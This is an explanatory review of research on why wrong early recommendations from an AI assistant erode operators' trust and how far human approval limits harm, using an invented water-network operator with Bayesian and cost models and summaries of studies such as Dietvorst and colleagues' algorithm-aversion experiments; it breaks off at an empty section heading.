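# Why inaccurate AI recommendations make operators distrust an assistant, and how far human control limits the damage

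## Background: distrust, algorithm aversion and human control

An AI assistant for operational work monitors, for example, a water network or a queue of insurance claims, and recommends what the person in charge should do next. Some of its recommendations are wrong, and errors may be more common in the first weeks, before engineers have adapted the system to local conditions. Researchers in human factors, psychology and management have studied for decades how such errors affect the people who receive them, and how well human decisions protect against them.

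Joan, an invented operator, runs a regional water network on the night shift. She decides which pumps to start, which valves to throttle and when to send out a repair crew. Her company installs an assistant that reads the same sensors she does and recommends an action whenever pressure or flow drifts. In the first month its accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right, is 60%. Its errors include mistaking a faulty sensor for a leak and recommending a pump that is out of service. Engineers then correct it, and from the second month its accuracy is 90%. Throughout, no recommendation takes effect unless Joan approves it.

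Two claims about a case like Joan's need testing. The first is that the bad month makes her distrust the assistant and that her distrust outlasts the errors, so she goes on ignoring advice that has become good. The second is that her approval prevents harm, so the same bad month would have done more damage if the assistant had worked the pumps by itself. The claims are slightly in tension, because Joan's approval protects the network only while she checks what she approves, and she checks partly because she doubts the assistant. If she distrusted it completely, its errors could not hurt the network, but the company would gain nothing from having bought it.

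### Trust and reliance

The standard account of trust in machines comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which drew together work on trust between people and trust in automated systems. They treat trust as a person's attitude that an agent, such as a colleague or a piece of software, will help her reach her goals when she faces uncertainty and has something to lose. Reliance is what she then does, which for Joan means following recommendations, checking them or ignoring them.

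Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, and they borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Joan believes that the assistant confuses faulty sensors with leaks, so she has little trust in its leak warnings and intends to check the raw readings before approving any of them. At three in the morning, with six alarms open, she approves one without checking. She has relied on the assistant even though she trusts it no more than before. Conversely, Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance.

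*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, the paper's word for reliance. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. Because this result compares different people, it does not show whether a given operator relies less on the assistant when her own trust falls, which is what the first claim needs. It is still a reason to be careful with the evidence, since operators who report low trust in a survey may still be using the assistant, and those who ignore its recommendations may have reasons other than distrust.

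Trust and reliance also influence each other. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of driving automation, describes a loop in which a driver's perception of how well the automation performs influences her trust, and her trust informs her reliance. A driver who trusts the system leaves it switched on and monitors the driving less. Joan's equivalent would be approving recommendations quickly, without opening the sensor traces. The loop suggests one way for distrust to outlast its cause. If Joan stops reading the recommendations, she no longer sees how good they are and doesn't notice that they improve in the second month.

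### Warranted distrust and algorithm aversion

Lee and See judge trust by how well it matches what the system can do, which they call calibration. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. By this definition Joan is well calibrated in the assistant's first month, although in ordinary usage she distrusts it. Lee and See also define two finer measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. With poor resolution, a large improvement in the assistant produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or time. An operator with high functional specificity might trust the pump scheduling but doubt the leak warnings, while a less discriminating colleague has one opinion of the whole system.

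Whether Joan should follow the assistant depends on how its capability compares with her own judgement. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, centres on this comparison. In it, a rational decision maker relies on an aid only when doing so raises gains or cuts losses. Suppose that Joan on her own picks the right action in 75 situations out of 100.

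In the first month, the assistant is right in 60 of every hundred situations. If the operator always followed it, she would make 40 errors instead of the 25 she makes alone. Her low trust is warranted distrust, meaning low trust in an assistant that performs worse than she would alone, and acting on it prevents 15 errors per hundred situations. From the second month, the assistant is right in 90, so always following it would leave 10 errors, 15 fewer than she makes alone. If she still ignores it, her behaviour fits the term algorithm aversion, which means avoiding an algorithm that performs better than the available human, especially after seeing it err.

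The arithmetic assumes that all errors are equally serious, which isn't true on a water network, and that she must follow the assistant always or never. If its successes and failures are independent of hers, then even in the first month the assistant is right where she would have been wrong in about 15 of every 100 situations, and wrong where she would have been right in about 30. Warranted distrust is therefore a good reason not to follow the assistant by default, but a weaker reason never to look at it, provided she has some way of telling these two kinds of situation apart.

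Continued avoidance does not prove that an operator is being unreasonable, either. Suppose Joan, who is right 75% of the time, receives 100 recommendations a month and judges the assistant by its whole record, which in Lee and See's terms is low temporal specificity. The assistant is right 60% of the time in the first month. Engineers then improve it to 90% without telling her, but its overall record reaches 75% only on the last day of the second month. If she goes by that record, she ignores the better assistant all month and makes about 15 errors she could have avoided. The first claim becomes interesting where avoidance lasts longer than judging by the whole record would explain, or where people hold an error against a machine that they would forgive in a person.

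Some researchers expect early unreliability to do lasting damage to trust. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* compared people whose aid became more reliable with people whose aid became less reliable. It hypothesized that trust would fall in both groups, because low reliability early on may stop trust from developing. If an operator's trust fell while her aid improved, her trust would be lower than a running tally of the aid's performance would predict.

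MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* defines the term more broadly, as any reluctance, conscious or not, to accept algorithmic recommendations, whether or not they are good. Its example is an experiment at the fashion group Tapestry, where employees who allocate stock to shops received recommendations from either a simple algorithm they could inspect or an opaque machine-learning model. The allocators overruled the simple algorithm more, partly because they could look inside it and troubleshoot. Knowing that colleagues had developed and tested the opaque model made them more willing to accept it. Under the broad definition, every overruling counts as aversion, even if the allocator was right. Joan's first and second months would also get the same label. The narrow sense is more useful for her case because the 2015 experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name concerned algorithms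 that outperformed people, and an assistant in a troubled first month may not outperform them.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

An older classification, published by Parasuraman and Riley in 1997, describes behaviour rather than attitudes. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, as when Joan ignores or switches off an aid that would have helped her. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Abuse is automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that designers and managers leave the operator with whatever tasks remain. Lee and See give an example of disuse, in which some paper mill operators rejected their automated controllers, and one of misuse, in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off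 course for 24 hours and ran aground.

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. When bursts are rare, even a good burst detector can produce mostly false alerts. An operator then has good reason to ignore them, but risks missing a real burst.

Automation bias, a kind of misuse, matters greatly for the second claim. It means following an aid's output without adequate checking, including when the output is wrong, and it causes two kinds of error. Joan commits an error of commission if she approves a wrong recommendation that the sensor traces would have exposed, and an error of omission if she misses a burst because the assistant raised no alert. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices,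 and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Joan's experience on the network would therefore not make her immune.

The same kind of task can lead people to rely on an aid too much or too little. Dzindolet and colleagues report experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. In one version, students saw a computer aid's answer before giving their own. The aid was right in 60%, 75% or 90% of cases, depending on the group. Students erred on 27% of the pictures that the aid got wrong and on 13% of those it got right, regardless of the aid's overall accuracy. In another version, students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they could earn cafeteria coupons based on either their own answers or the aid's for ten random pictures. Among students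 who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers.

Dzindolet and colleagues interpret the first result as misuse and the second as disuse, and attribute the difference to when students saw the aid's verdict. The second interpretation is sound, but the first is less certain, because a student who sensibly relied on a 90% accurate aid would also err more often where the aid erred. The two versions also measured different things, one the aid's influence on each picture and the other a single choice between self and machine. The contrast is still relevant to Joan, who sees the recommendation before she has made up her own mind. She could be swayed by individual recommendations and still say, if her manager asked, that she would prefer to work without the assistant.

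### Degrees of human control

Several arrangements lie between a machine that advises and one that acts alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. The paper's ten-level scale for decisions and actions runs from no machine help at level 1 to a machine that acts regardless of human input at level 10. Four arrangements on that scale matter for Joan.

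| Arrangement | Level | Who starts the pump | What happens if Joan does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 2 to 4 | Joan, with her own controls | The pump stays off |
| Approval | 5 | The assistant, once Joan agrees | The pump stays off |
| Veto | 6 | The assistant, unless Joan objects in time | The pump starts |
| Full automation | 7 to 10 | The assistant | The pump starts, and Joan may or may not hear of it |

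Human-in-the-loop control, strictly defined, means that a recommendation takes effect only if a person approves or edits it. Advice and approval both meet this definition. Under full automation, the output takes effect with no human decision on the case. A veto falls in between, because the recommendation takes effect unless a person stops it. The last column shows why this is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If Joan is busy with another alarm, a wrong recommendation lapses under approval but goes through under veto. However, a right recommendation also lapses under approval if she never gets to it, and a burst main goes on leaking.

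Joan's control is also limited because her approval comes at the third of the four stages, where the decision is made. In the first two, the assistant may already have chosen which sensors to display and labelled a pressure drop as a leak. If it made a mistake there, she is checking its recommendation against evidence it selected, and the two will tend to agree. To catch such a mistake, she needs information about the network that the assistant has not selected or interpreted.

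So the second claim depends on what share of the wrong recommendations Joan stops. She might catch nearly all of the 40 in the first hundred or very few, and having an approval button doesn't show which. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias: The Downside of Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The danger is probably smaller in Joan's bad month, when errors are frequent and she is wary, than a year later, when the assistant is nearly always right and she has come to expect it to be.

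### What different kinds of evidence can show

Simple models are the easiest evidence to produce on both claims. A few lines of arithmetic, like the running tally, can show how long operators would avoid the assistant if they learned in a given way, or how much harm a reviewer would prevent if she caught a given share of errors, but they cannot show that people learn or review that way.

Experiments in which people choose between an algorithm and a person can distinguish aversion from good sense, because the experimenter knows which of the two performs better. However, a volunteer who makes one choice for a small payment is in a different position from an operator who uses the same assistant every night. To find out whether early errors do more damage than late ones, researchers have to vary the timing of errors while keeping their number fixed. In a deployed system, the two usually change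 together. Simulator studies are somewhat less precise, but they let researchers observe people running a process over many trials while handling other work, and record both trust and reliance.

Some experiments on human control test whether people use an algorithm more when they can adjust its output, and others test whether reviewers stop wrong recommendations. Evidence that control increases use does not imply that it helps reviewers catch errors. It may even make them catch fewer, since people who feel in control may check less.

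Records of deployed systems cover experienced staff, real losses and months of use, which laboratory studies lack, but they seldom include a comparison. A company rarely runs two identical systems, one with a human decision and one without, and by the time an assistant has improved, its interface, the training and some of the staff may have changed as well. Logs also tend to capture wrong approvals better than wrong rejections. If Joan approves a wrong recommendation, the mistake soon shows up in the network, but when she rejects a right one, the pump stays off and the log may not show that the assistant was correct.

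## What simple models predict about errors, trust and human review

Joan's running tally covered every recommendation the assistant made, including those she ignored. This gave her more information than operators often have, because those who stop using a tool often stop finding out how well it works. Simple probability models show how much this missing feedback matters for the claim that early errors cause lasting distrust. For the claim that Joan's approval prevents harm, the useful models are those that compare the harm from errors with the effort of checking.

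### How one early error can end the learning

Suppose Joan learns as well as anyone could from what she sees. Before the assistant's first night, she expects it to be right 80% of the time. Statisticians write such a belief as Beta(8,2), meaning she holds it as firmly as if she had already seen eight right recommendations and two wrong ones. Each right recommendation adds one to the first number, and each wrong one adds one to the second. Her estimate of the assistant's accuracy is the first number divided by the sum of the two. This is the Beta-binomial model, which applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence. Joan is right 75% of the time on her own, so she stops consulting the assistant when her estimate falls below 75%. All the numbers are illustrative.

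The assistant now makes ten recommendations, five wrong and five right. The table shows what Joan's estimate would be at each point if she kept watching, and where she actually stops.

| Recommendations so far | Five errors, then five successes | Five successes, then five errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.73 (stops here) | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.72 (stops here) |
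| 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

If the errors come first, the first one lowers Joan's estimate to 8/11 and she stops using the tool. If the successes come first, her estimate rises to 13/15, and she stops only when the third error, on the eighth recommendation, lowers it to 13/18. If she had watched all ten, her estimate would have ended at 13/20 either way, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever the order of the evidence. Order matters here only because Joan stops seeing results when she stops using the tool.

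Her low opinion after one error would also be very easy to reverse. If engineers repaired the assistant that same night, one right recommendation would raise her estimate to 9/12, exactly 0.75, which is enough for her to consult it again. But she never sees that recommendation because she has already stopped consulting the assistant.

Bad luck can also lead Joan to abandon an assistant that was good from the start. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that she eventually abandons it under this rule is about 18%. More than half of that comes from the 10% chance that the first recommendation is wrong. She is certain to eventually abandon an assistant that is right 60% of the time, and will then miss any later improvement. An operator can therefore permanently avoid a good assistant without being prejudiced against machines.

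How often this happens depends strongly on the starting belief and the stopping rule. If Joan had started with Beta(80,20), the same expectation held ten times as firmly, it would have taken seven errors in a row to make her stop consulting the assistant. The rule also leaves out the long-term benefit of learning how good the assistant is. An operator who expects to work with it for years has good reason to consult it a few more times to find out.

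The threshold of 0.75 may also be too strict, because Joan's own analysis takes effort. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a user who either accepts a recommendation or solves the task alone. A right decision adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts β, and solving the task alone subtracts λ. If the user alone is right with probability a, she should therefore accept any recommendation that is right with probability greater than a − λ/(1+β). With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, even a user who never makes mistakes should accept a recommendation that is more than 75% likely to be right. If β = 1 and Joan's own analysis subtracts 0.2, her threshold falls to 0.65, and she would give up on the assistant only after three errors in a row.

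*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how closely people follow the Beta-binomial model. Its 240 online participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images, with ten trials of each task. The scripted AI answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on images. On every trial participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then estimated its chance of being right next time. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. If Joan learned at that speed, her estimate would be 0.76 after the first error and she would keep using the assistant. After a second error it would be 0.73 and she would stop, one error later than if she followed Bayes' rule.

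Participants who thought the AI more accurate also delegated more, as the models assume. But the experiment could not have produced Joan's trap, because Biswas and colleagues showed participants the AI's answer and the correct one on every trial, whether or not they had delegated. The figure of one half combines the steps people took after errors and after successes, so we can't tell from it whether errors weighed more than successes.

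Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. When an estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, the starting estimate in the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems a little harsh, since the AI was presented as the same one in both tasks, and poor performance in one is some evidence about the next. Bad leak warnings could therefore lower Joan's expectations of the pump scheduling before she has tried it.

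### When acting is the only way to find out

Joan could also keep reading the recommendations but learn only in some cases whether they were right. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan analyse a decision maker who supervises a machine over a long series of cases, such as whether to perform a biopsy. In each case the machine recommends whether to act, the person forms her own view, and she makes the decision. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is, and she revises her belief by Bayes' rule whenever she learns whether it was right. She learns this only if she acts, since only a biopsy shows whether the disease is there. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias. For Joan, acting means sending a crew to dig, which shows whether there is a leak.

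The decision maker follows the machine when she is confident that it is better than she is, and her own judgement when she is confident that it is worse. When she is less sure, she acts either only when her judgement and the machine's recommendation both favour acting or whenever at least one of them does, depending on the costs and accuracies involved.

If the machine is better but cases that need action are rare enough, Joan's belief never settles. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better machine flags 90% of real leaks and 10% of sound pipes, while a worse one flags 70% and 30%. When a crew follows an alert and finds a leak, the odds that Joan has the better machine rise by a factor of about 1.3 (90 divided by 70). When the crew finds nothing, the odds fall to a third of what they were (10 divided by 30). As long as she follows the machine, Joan learns only whether its alerts were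 right, so she can't count the many times it was rightly silent. With these numbers, her belief that she has the better machine drifts downwards whenever fewer than about a third of cases are real leaks, even though she does have it.

Eventually she goes back to her own judgement and sends crews on her own hunches. Some crews find nothing, and she sees that the machine had advised against going. Her belief in it therefore rises until she follows it again, and the cycle restarts. According to the paper's abstract, she "never fully ignores but regularly overrules it".

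This decision maker is better off than the Joan who stopped consulting the assistant after one error, because she still sees the machine's recommendations when she overrules them and can learn when it is right. People may systematically override an algorithm because their situation keeps them from learning how good it is, as ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, pointed out when it announced the paper. An observer might mistake this for algorithm aversion.

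The same selective learning can produce misplaced trust. If the machine is worse but cases that need action are common, following it produces mostly hits, and the decision maker may settle permanently on the belief that it is better. With the numbers above, this can happen when more than about two thirds of cases need action, as might be true on a network that leaks constantly.

De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a decision maker who gives the machine's errors more weight than Bayes' rule would. Where real cases are rare, a little extra weight still leaves her wavering, but a lot makes her permanently reject the better machine. Enough extra weight also protects her from a worse machine, because she never comes to trust it. An operator who overweights errors is therefore safer while the assistant performs badly, but more likely to miss the benefits when it later performs well.

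In the model, the problem disappears if the decision maker sees in every case whether the machine was right, whether or not she acted. Her belief then converges on the truth. It also converges if she draws the full inference from unverified cases, for example by noting how often the machine raises an alert and how often it agrees with her, but that is hard to do on a night shift. A water company could instead inspect a sample of the sites where Joan rejected a leak warning and tell her what the crews found. The assumption that she learns nothing when she doesn't act also fits small leaks better than burst mains, which become obvious without an inspection.

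Even with full feedback, her estimate would still include old evidence, which is why her running tally took the whole second month to climb back to 75%. The Beta-binomial model and de Véricourt and Gurkan's model both treat accuracy as fixed, so neither describes a learner who knows that engineers have repaired the tool. Such a learner should discount what she saw before the repair. Trust models fitted to real operators' data can estimate how fast they do so.

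### Why a good alarm is mostly wrong about rare faults

The rarity of real cases also affects how many of an operator's alerts are true. If 20 of 1,000 pressure readings (2%) come from real leaks, an alarm with 90% sensitivity catches 18 of them and misses two. If its specificity is also 90%, it stays silent on 882 of the 980 harmless readings and sounds on the other 98. The operator receives 116 alerts, of which 18 are true, so the alarm's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are true, is about 16%.

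Engineers could truthfully report that this alarm classifies 90% of readings correctly, and Joan could still be right that five in six alerts are false, because her figure covers only the readings that set off the alarm. An alarm that never sounded would classify 98% of readings correctly but find no leaks. For half of the alerts to be true at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98.2%.

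False alarms are a well-known reason that operators ignore alerts, but a low share of true alerts doesn't by itself justify ignoring them. If Joan answers every alert, crews make 98 wasted trips and find 18 leaks. Answering every alert is better than ignoring them all if an undetected leak does more harm than about 5.4 wasted trips.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion for whether Joan should rely on the alarm or on herself. It combines how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how likely a failure is, and the gains and losses from right and wrong decisions. Suppose that Joan, reading the traces without the alarm, would find 14 of the 20 leaks and send 20 crews for nothing. The alarm finds four more leaks but causes 78 more wasted trips, so it is the better detector only if a missed leak costs more than about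 20 wasted trips. If a missed leak costs only as much as ten wasted trips, her distrust is warranted, even though the alarm is much more sensitive than she is.

### The expected harm of a recommendation

The same kind of bookkeeping applies to Joan's approval. For each recommendation, full automation has an expected cost of

e × L

and human review has an expected cost of

e(1 − d)L + (1 − e)fG + c.

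| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the bad month |
|---|---|---|
| e | Error rate: the share of recommendations that are wrong | 0.30 |
| L | Loss when a wrong recommendation takes effect | 100 |
| d | Detection rate: the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer stops | 0.8 |
| f | Share of right recommendations she rejects by mistake | 0.1 |
| G | Gain lost when she rejects a right one | 20 |
| c | Cost of reviewing one recommendation | 2 |

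The first term in the cost of review covers the errors she lets through, the second covers the good advice she blocks, and c covers her time. Review is therefore worthwhile when edL, the loss she prevents, exceeds (1 − e)fG + c. The values are invented, and L, G and c are in the same unit, such as hundreds of pounds.

| Situation | Full automation | Review | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
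| e = 0.30, d = 0.8, L = 100 | 30 | 9.4 | 16 |
| e = 0.01, d = 0.4, L = 100 | 1 | 4.58 | 21.8 |
| e = 0.01, d = 0.4, L = 1,000 | 10 | 9.98 | 21.8 |

In the bad month, human review cuts the expected cost by more than two thirds. Even a reviewer who stopped only 12% of the wrong recommendations would do slightly better than full automation if the other values stayed the same. This supports the claim that human approval limits the damage from a poor assistant, provided that errors cost as much as the example assumes.

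When the assistant is right 99% of the time, review at the same stakes costs more than four times as much as automation. Even if Joan caught every error, her time and the good advice she blocks would cost 3.98 per recommendation, while the errors under automation cost only 1. Review draws level with automation only at higher stakes, such as when a wrong action costs 1,000.

The last column shows total distrust. A reviewer who rejects everything stops every error, so her costs no longer include L, but she loses the gain from every right recommendation. In the bad month, total distrust costs about half as much as automation but much more than selective review. With the accurate assistant, it has by far the highest cost of any arrangement at either level of stakes. A manager who counted only wrong actions would find none in either period.

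*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. If a field is correct with probability q, reviewed fields still contain errors at a rate r, a check costs c and an error costs L, review is worthwhile only when q is below 1 − r − c/L. For example, if 2% of fields are still wrong after review and a check costs a fiftieth as much as an error, only fields with less than a 96% chance of being correct are worth checking. No single confidence threshold suits every field, because L, c and the reviewer's skill differ. The rule has no separate term for good output that the reviewer spoils, so it tends to favour review when a rejected recommendation means a lost opportunity.

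### How well the reviewer must discriminate

The harm formula counts a loss of G for each right recommendation that Joan rejects. This is easiest to picture if she then does nothing, but more often she has to find her own answer in the time left. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) models that situation. The paper dates from the late 1980s, the era of expert systems, and appeared online in 2013. In its example, the aid is right 70% of the time and a user working alone is right 60% of the time. A user who studies the aid's advice and then rejects it is right only 40% of the time, because studying it has used up time.

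If she accepts half of the advice and cannot tell good from bad, she ends up right 55% of the time (half of 70% plus half of 40%). She would be right 60% of the time if she ignored the aid and 70% if she accepted everything. If she accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong, she is right 66% of the time. Lehner and colleagues present this as an improvement that more than justifies the effort of considering the advice, but it is still less than she would get by approving everything unread. On their assumptions, she needs to accept about 78% of the right advice and reject about 78% of the wrong to beat blind approval. A reviewer who accepts 90% of the right advice and 10% of the wrong is right 68% of the time with an aid that is right only 55% of the time, which is almost as good as blind approval of the 70% aid.

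Knowing her own limits can help a user as much as knowing the aid's. Lehner and colleagues also consider a user who decides, before looking at any advice, whether she can solve the problem herself, and follows the aid when she thinks she can't. If she predicts her own success correctly 70% of the time, and that decision takes no time, she and the aid together are right 74% of the time. Joan, for example, might handle the old part of the network herself, because she knows it well, and leave a new district to the assistant.

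These results depend on the reviewer and the aid making different mistakes, so a reviewer trained on the same rules as the aid is a good deal less useful. Lehner and colleagues report only a small loss when the reviewer cannot solve any problem that the aid gets wrong, but in that comparison they also drop the penalty for time spent on rejected advice. With the penalty removed from both cases, the reviewer who accepts 70% of right and 30% of wrong advice would be right 74% of the time if her errors were independent of the aid's, and 67% if they overlapped completely.

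### What changes the detection rate

The detection rate has so far been a fixed number, but it depends on how long Joan looks, which depends on what she expects to find. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer whose checking removes errors at a diminishing rate. If a draft has an error with probability e, the chance that it still has one after r minutes of review is e·exp(−κr), where κ measures how effective the checking is. Each minute also delays other work, so below some level of risk, review isn't worth the delay.

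In the model, Joan should keep checking a draft until the harm from another minute's delay equals the harm from the errors that minute would prevent. Stopping at that point leaves the same risk however bad the draft was to begin with. If that remaining risk is 6%, Joan should check long enough to stop 80% of the errors of an assistant that is wrong 30% of the time. She should stop only 40% when its error rate falls to 10%, and she shouldn't check at all when the rate is 6% or below. In the first two cases, six wrong actions per hundred recommendations reach the network, so the more accurate assistant only saves time. A falling detection rate can therefore be a sensible response to a better assistant rather than a sign of complacency, although the logs would look much the same in both cases.

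In *Queue & AI*, the reviewer has the right incentives. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) separates the worker, who weighs success against her own effort, from the institution, which judges her by outcomes. If a flooded street harms the company far more than it harms Joan, she will check less than the company wants. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), an automated system decides some cases itself and refers others to a person, whose expected loss from wrong decisions depends on how many cases she is handling. The benefit of sending Joan one more recommendation then depends on how many she already has.

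A little checking can be much better than none. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which the reviewer was a language model, so its behavior may not carry over to people. Each draft had nine lines, looking up one line took 3 minutes, and a missed error lost 10 hours. Checking every line therefore saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts had an error (27 minutes divided by 600). When told the true error rate, the model nearly always checked either every line or none, and it switched between the two near 4.5%. In tests with 25 faulty drafts at each level of checking, one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, three caught 48% and nine caught them all. At those rates, a single lookup would save time on average when more than about 1.6% of drafts had an error.

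### Where the assumptions matter most

Reviewers need time to check an action before it takes effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about software that writes code, warns of workflows that include a person who sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work or lacks the authority to stop it. In each of these situations d is close to zero while c is not, so the company pays for review but has roughly the same losses as it would with automation. Delay can also cause losses on a water network, because a correct recommendation to close a valve loses value while it waits for approval. The formula can include this as a larger c, or as a loss of part of G even when Joan approves.

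L depends on whether someone can undo the action. If the assistant starts the wrong pump and a technician can stop it ten minutes later with little harm done, L might be 10 instead of 100. With the other bad-month values unchanged, automation costs 3 per recommendation and review costs 4, so Joan's approval isn't worth having even when 30% of the recommendations are wrong. If the action is a valve closure that could break a main, L might be 1,000, and her approval is clearly worth having in the bad month. It makes little sense to apply the same approval rule to both actions.

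An average loss also doesn't show which errors get through. Suppose 30 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and 24 of those errors cause a loss of 50 each while six cause a loss of 300 each, for an average of 100. If Joan stops the 24 smaller errors and misses the six larger ones, her detection rate is still 80%, but the total loss with review is 21.4 per recommendation, not the 9.4 calculated from the average. An experiment that measures d by counting errors would not detect this difference.

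The formula covers only the recommendations the assistant makes, so it leaves out the two leaks in 1,000 readings that set off no alarm. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the main US food assistance programme, shows how much such missed errors can matter. When the AI flagged 80% of the errors it could detect and human reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors among the flags, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors. Raising the human success rate to 100% increased that number to 21. Adding ordinary review, which can also find errors in cases the AI never flagged, increased it to 24 with the success rate still at 60%.

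Finally, d depends on what Joan knows that the assistant doesn't. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) places recommendations on a spectrum from those people can easily verify, like a route through a maze, to those they can't verify with the information they have. If the assistant recommends a pump that is out of service, Joan can check the maintenance board at a glance and will catch nearly all such errors. But if it wrongly attributes a pressure drop to a leak and she has only the same pressure sensor to go by, she may catch very few, however carefully she looks.

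## Experiments in which people choose between an algorithm and a person

Some operators may abandon a good assistant only because they stop seeing its results. To test whether people also judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's, researchers have to show participants the results first and then let them choose between the machine and the person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the phenomenon its name, did this in five studies.

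### A paid choice of forecaster

The 361 participants in Study 1, at the Wharton School's behavioural laboratory in Pennsylvania, played university admissions officers. They read details such as test scores, work experience and interview quality for real MBA applicants from past years, and forecast each applicant's percentile in the class on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect and career success. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

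One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw after each one how far off they had been. A second group saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone was then told that each of ten official forecasts would earn $1 if it was within five percentiles of the truth. Before making them, participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

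The model was more accurate than participants on the official forecasts, with an average error of 22.07 percentiles compared with 26.61. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 by choosing their own.

The table shows what participants chose in Study 1 and in Study 3b, a larger online study with a different task. The Study 1 counts come from *An example data analysis* and the Study 3b counts from *Reproducing the original findings*, which both recompute the results from the published data. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

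| What participants saw first | Chose the model, Study 1 | Confidence in the model, Study 1 | Chose the model, Study 3b | Confidence in the model, Study 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 59 of 91 (65%) | 3.04 | 145 of 267 (54%) | 3.75 |
| Their own results | 57 of 90 (63%) | 3.17 | 157 of 261 (60%) | 3.61 |
| The model's results | 23 of 90 (26%) | 2.49 | 111 of 253 (44%) | 3.34 |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 2.63 | 106 of 255 (42%) | 3.36 |

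In Study 1, 64% of participants who had not seen the model's results bet on it, compared with 24% of those who had. Seeing their own errors had no comparable effect on participants' willingness to bet on themselves. Missing feedback can't explain the difference, because participants could not end the practice after an early error.

Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts watched the model make the smaller average error during practice. In Study 1 only 61 of 90 did, because the model's advantage was modest and 15 forecasts are a small sample. Even those 61 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

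### Where the effect was weaker

In Studies 3a and 3b, participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and the model's average error was about half of theirs. Study 3a, with 410 people, gave a weaker result. Average confidence in the model was 3.40 in the control group and 3.34 among those who had seen only the model's results. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only those in the "both" group who had seen the model outperform them, the drop in the share of people choosing it was no longer statistically significant. They had seen weaker results in similar earlier studies, so they repeated the experiment in Study 3b with 1,036 people. The drop was clear this time, but it was about 15 percentage points, compared with 40 in Study 1.

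One possible reason is that people notice how much better a machine is and forgive it more when its advantage is large. But the studies also differed in other ways. Those on airline passengers recruited people online and paid them for a single forecast, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

In Study 4, participants chose between the model's forecasts and those of a stranger from Study 1. Those who had watched the model forecast still chose it less often than those who had not, so pride in one's own forecasts cannot fully explain the aversion. Pride may contribute, since people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. An operator like Joan chooses between her assistant and her own judgement, which is the situation where people were less willing to bet on the model.

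Study 2 put all 206 participants in the "both" condition and varied how they earned money. Participants paid for coming within 20 percentiles of the correct answer, an easier target than five, chose the model less often. They were about as confident in the model as other participants were, but more confident in themselves (3.20 compared with 2.67). People can therefore choose a model less often without thinking less of it, if the task feels easy enough to do alone.

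### How much of the lost confidence was deserved

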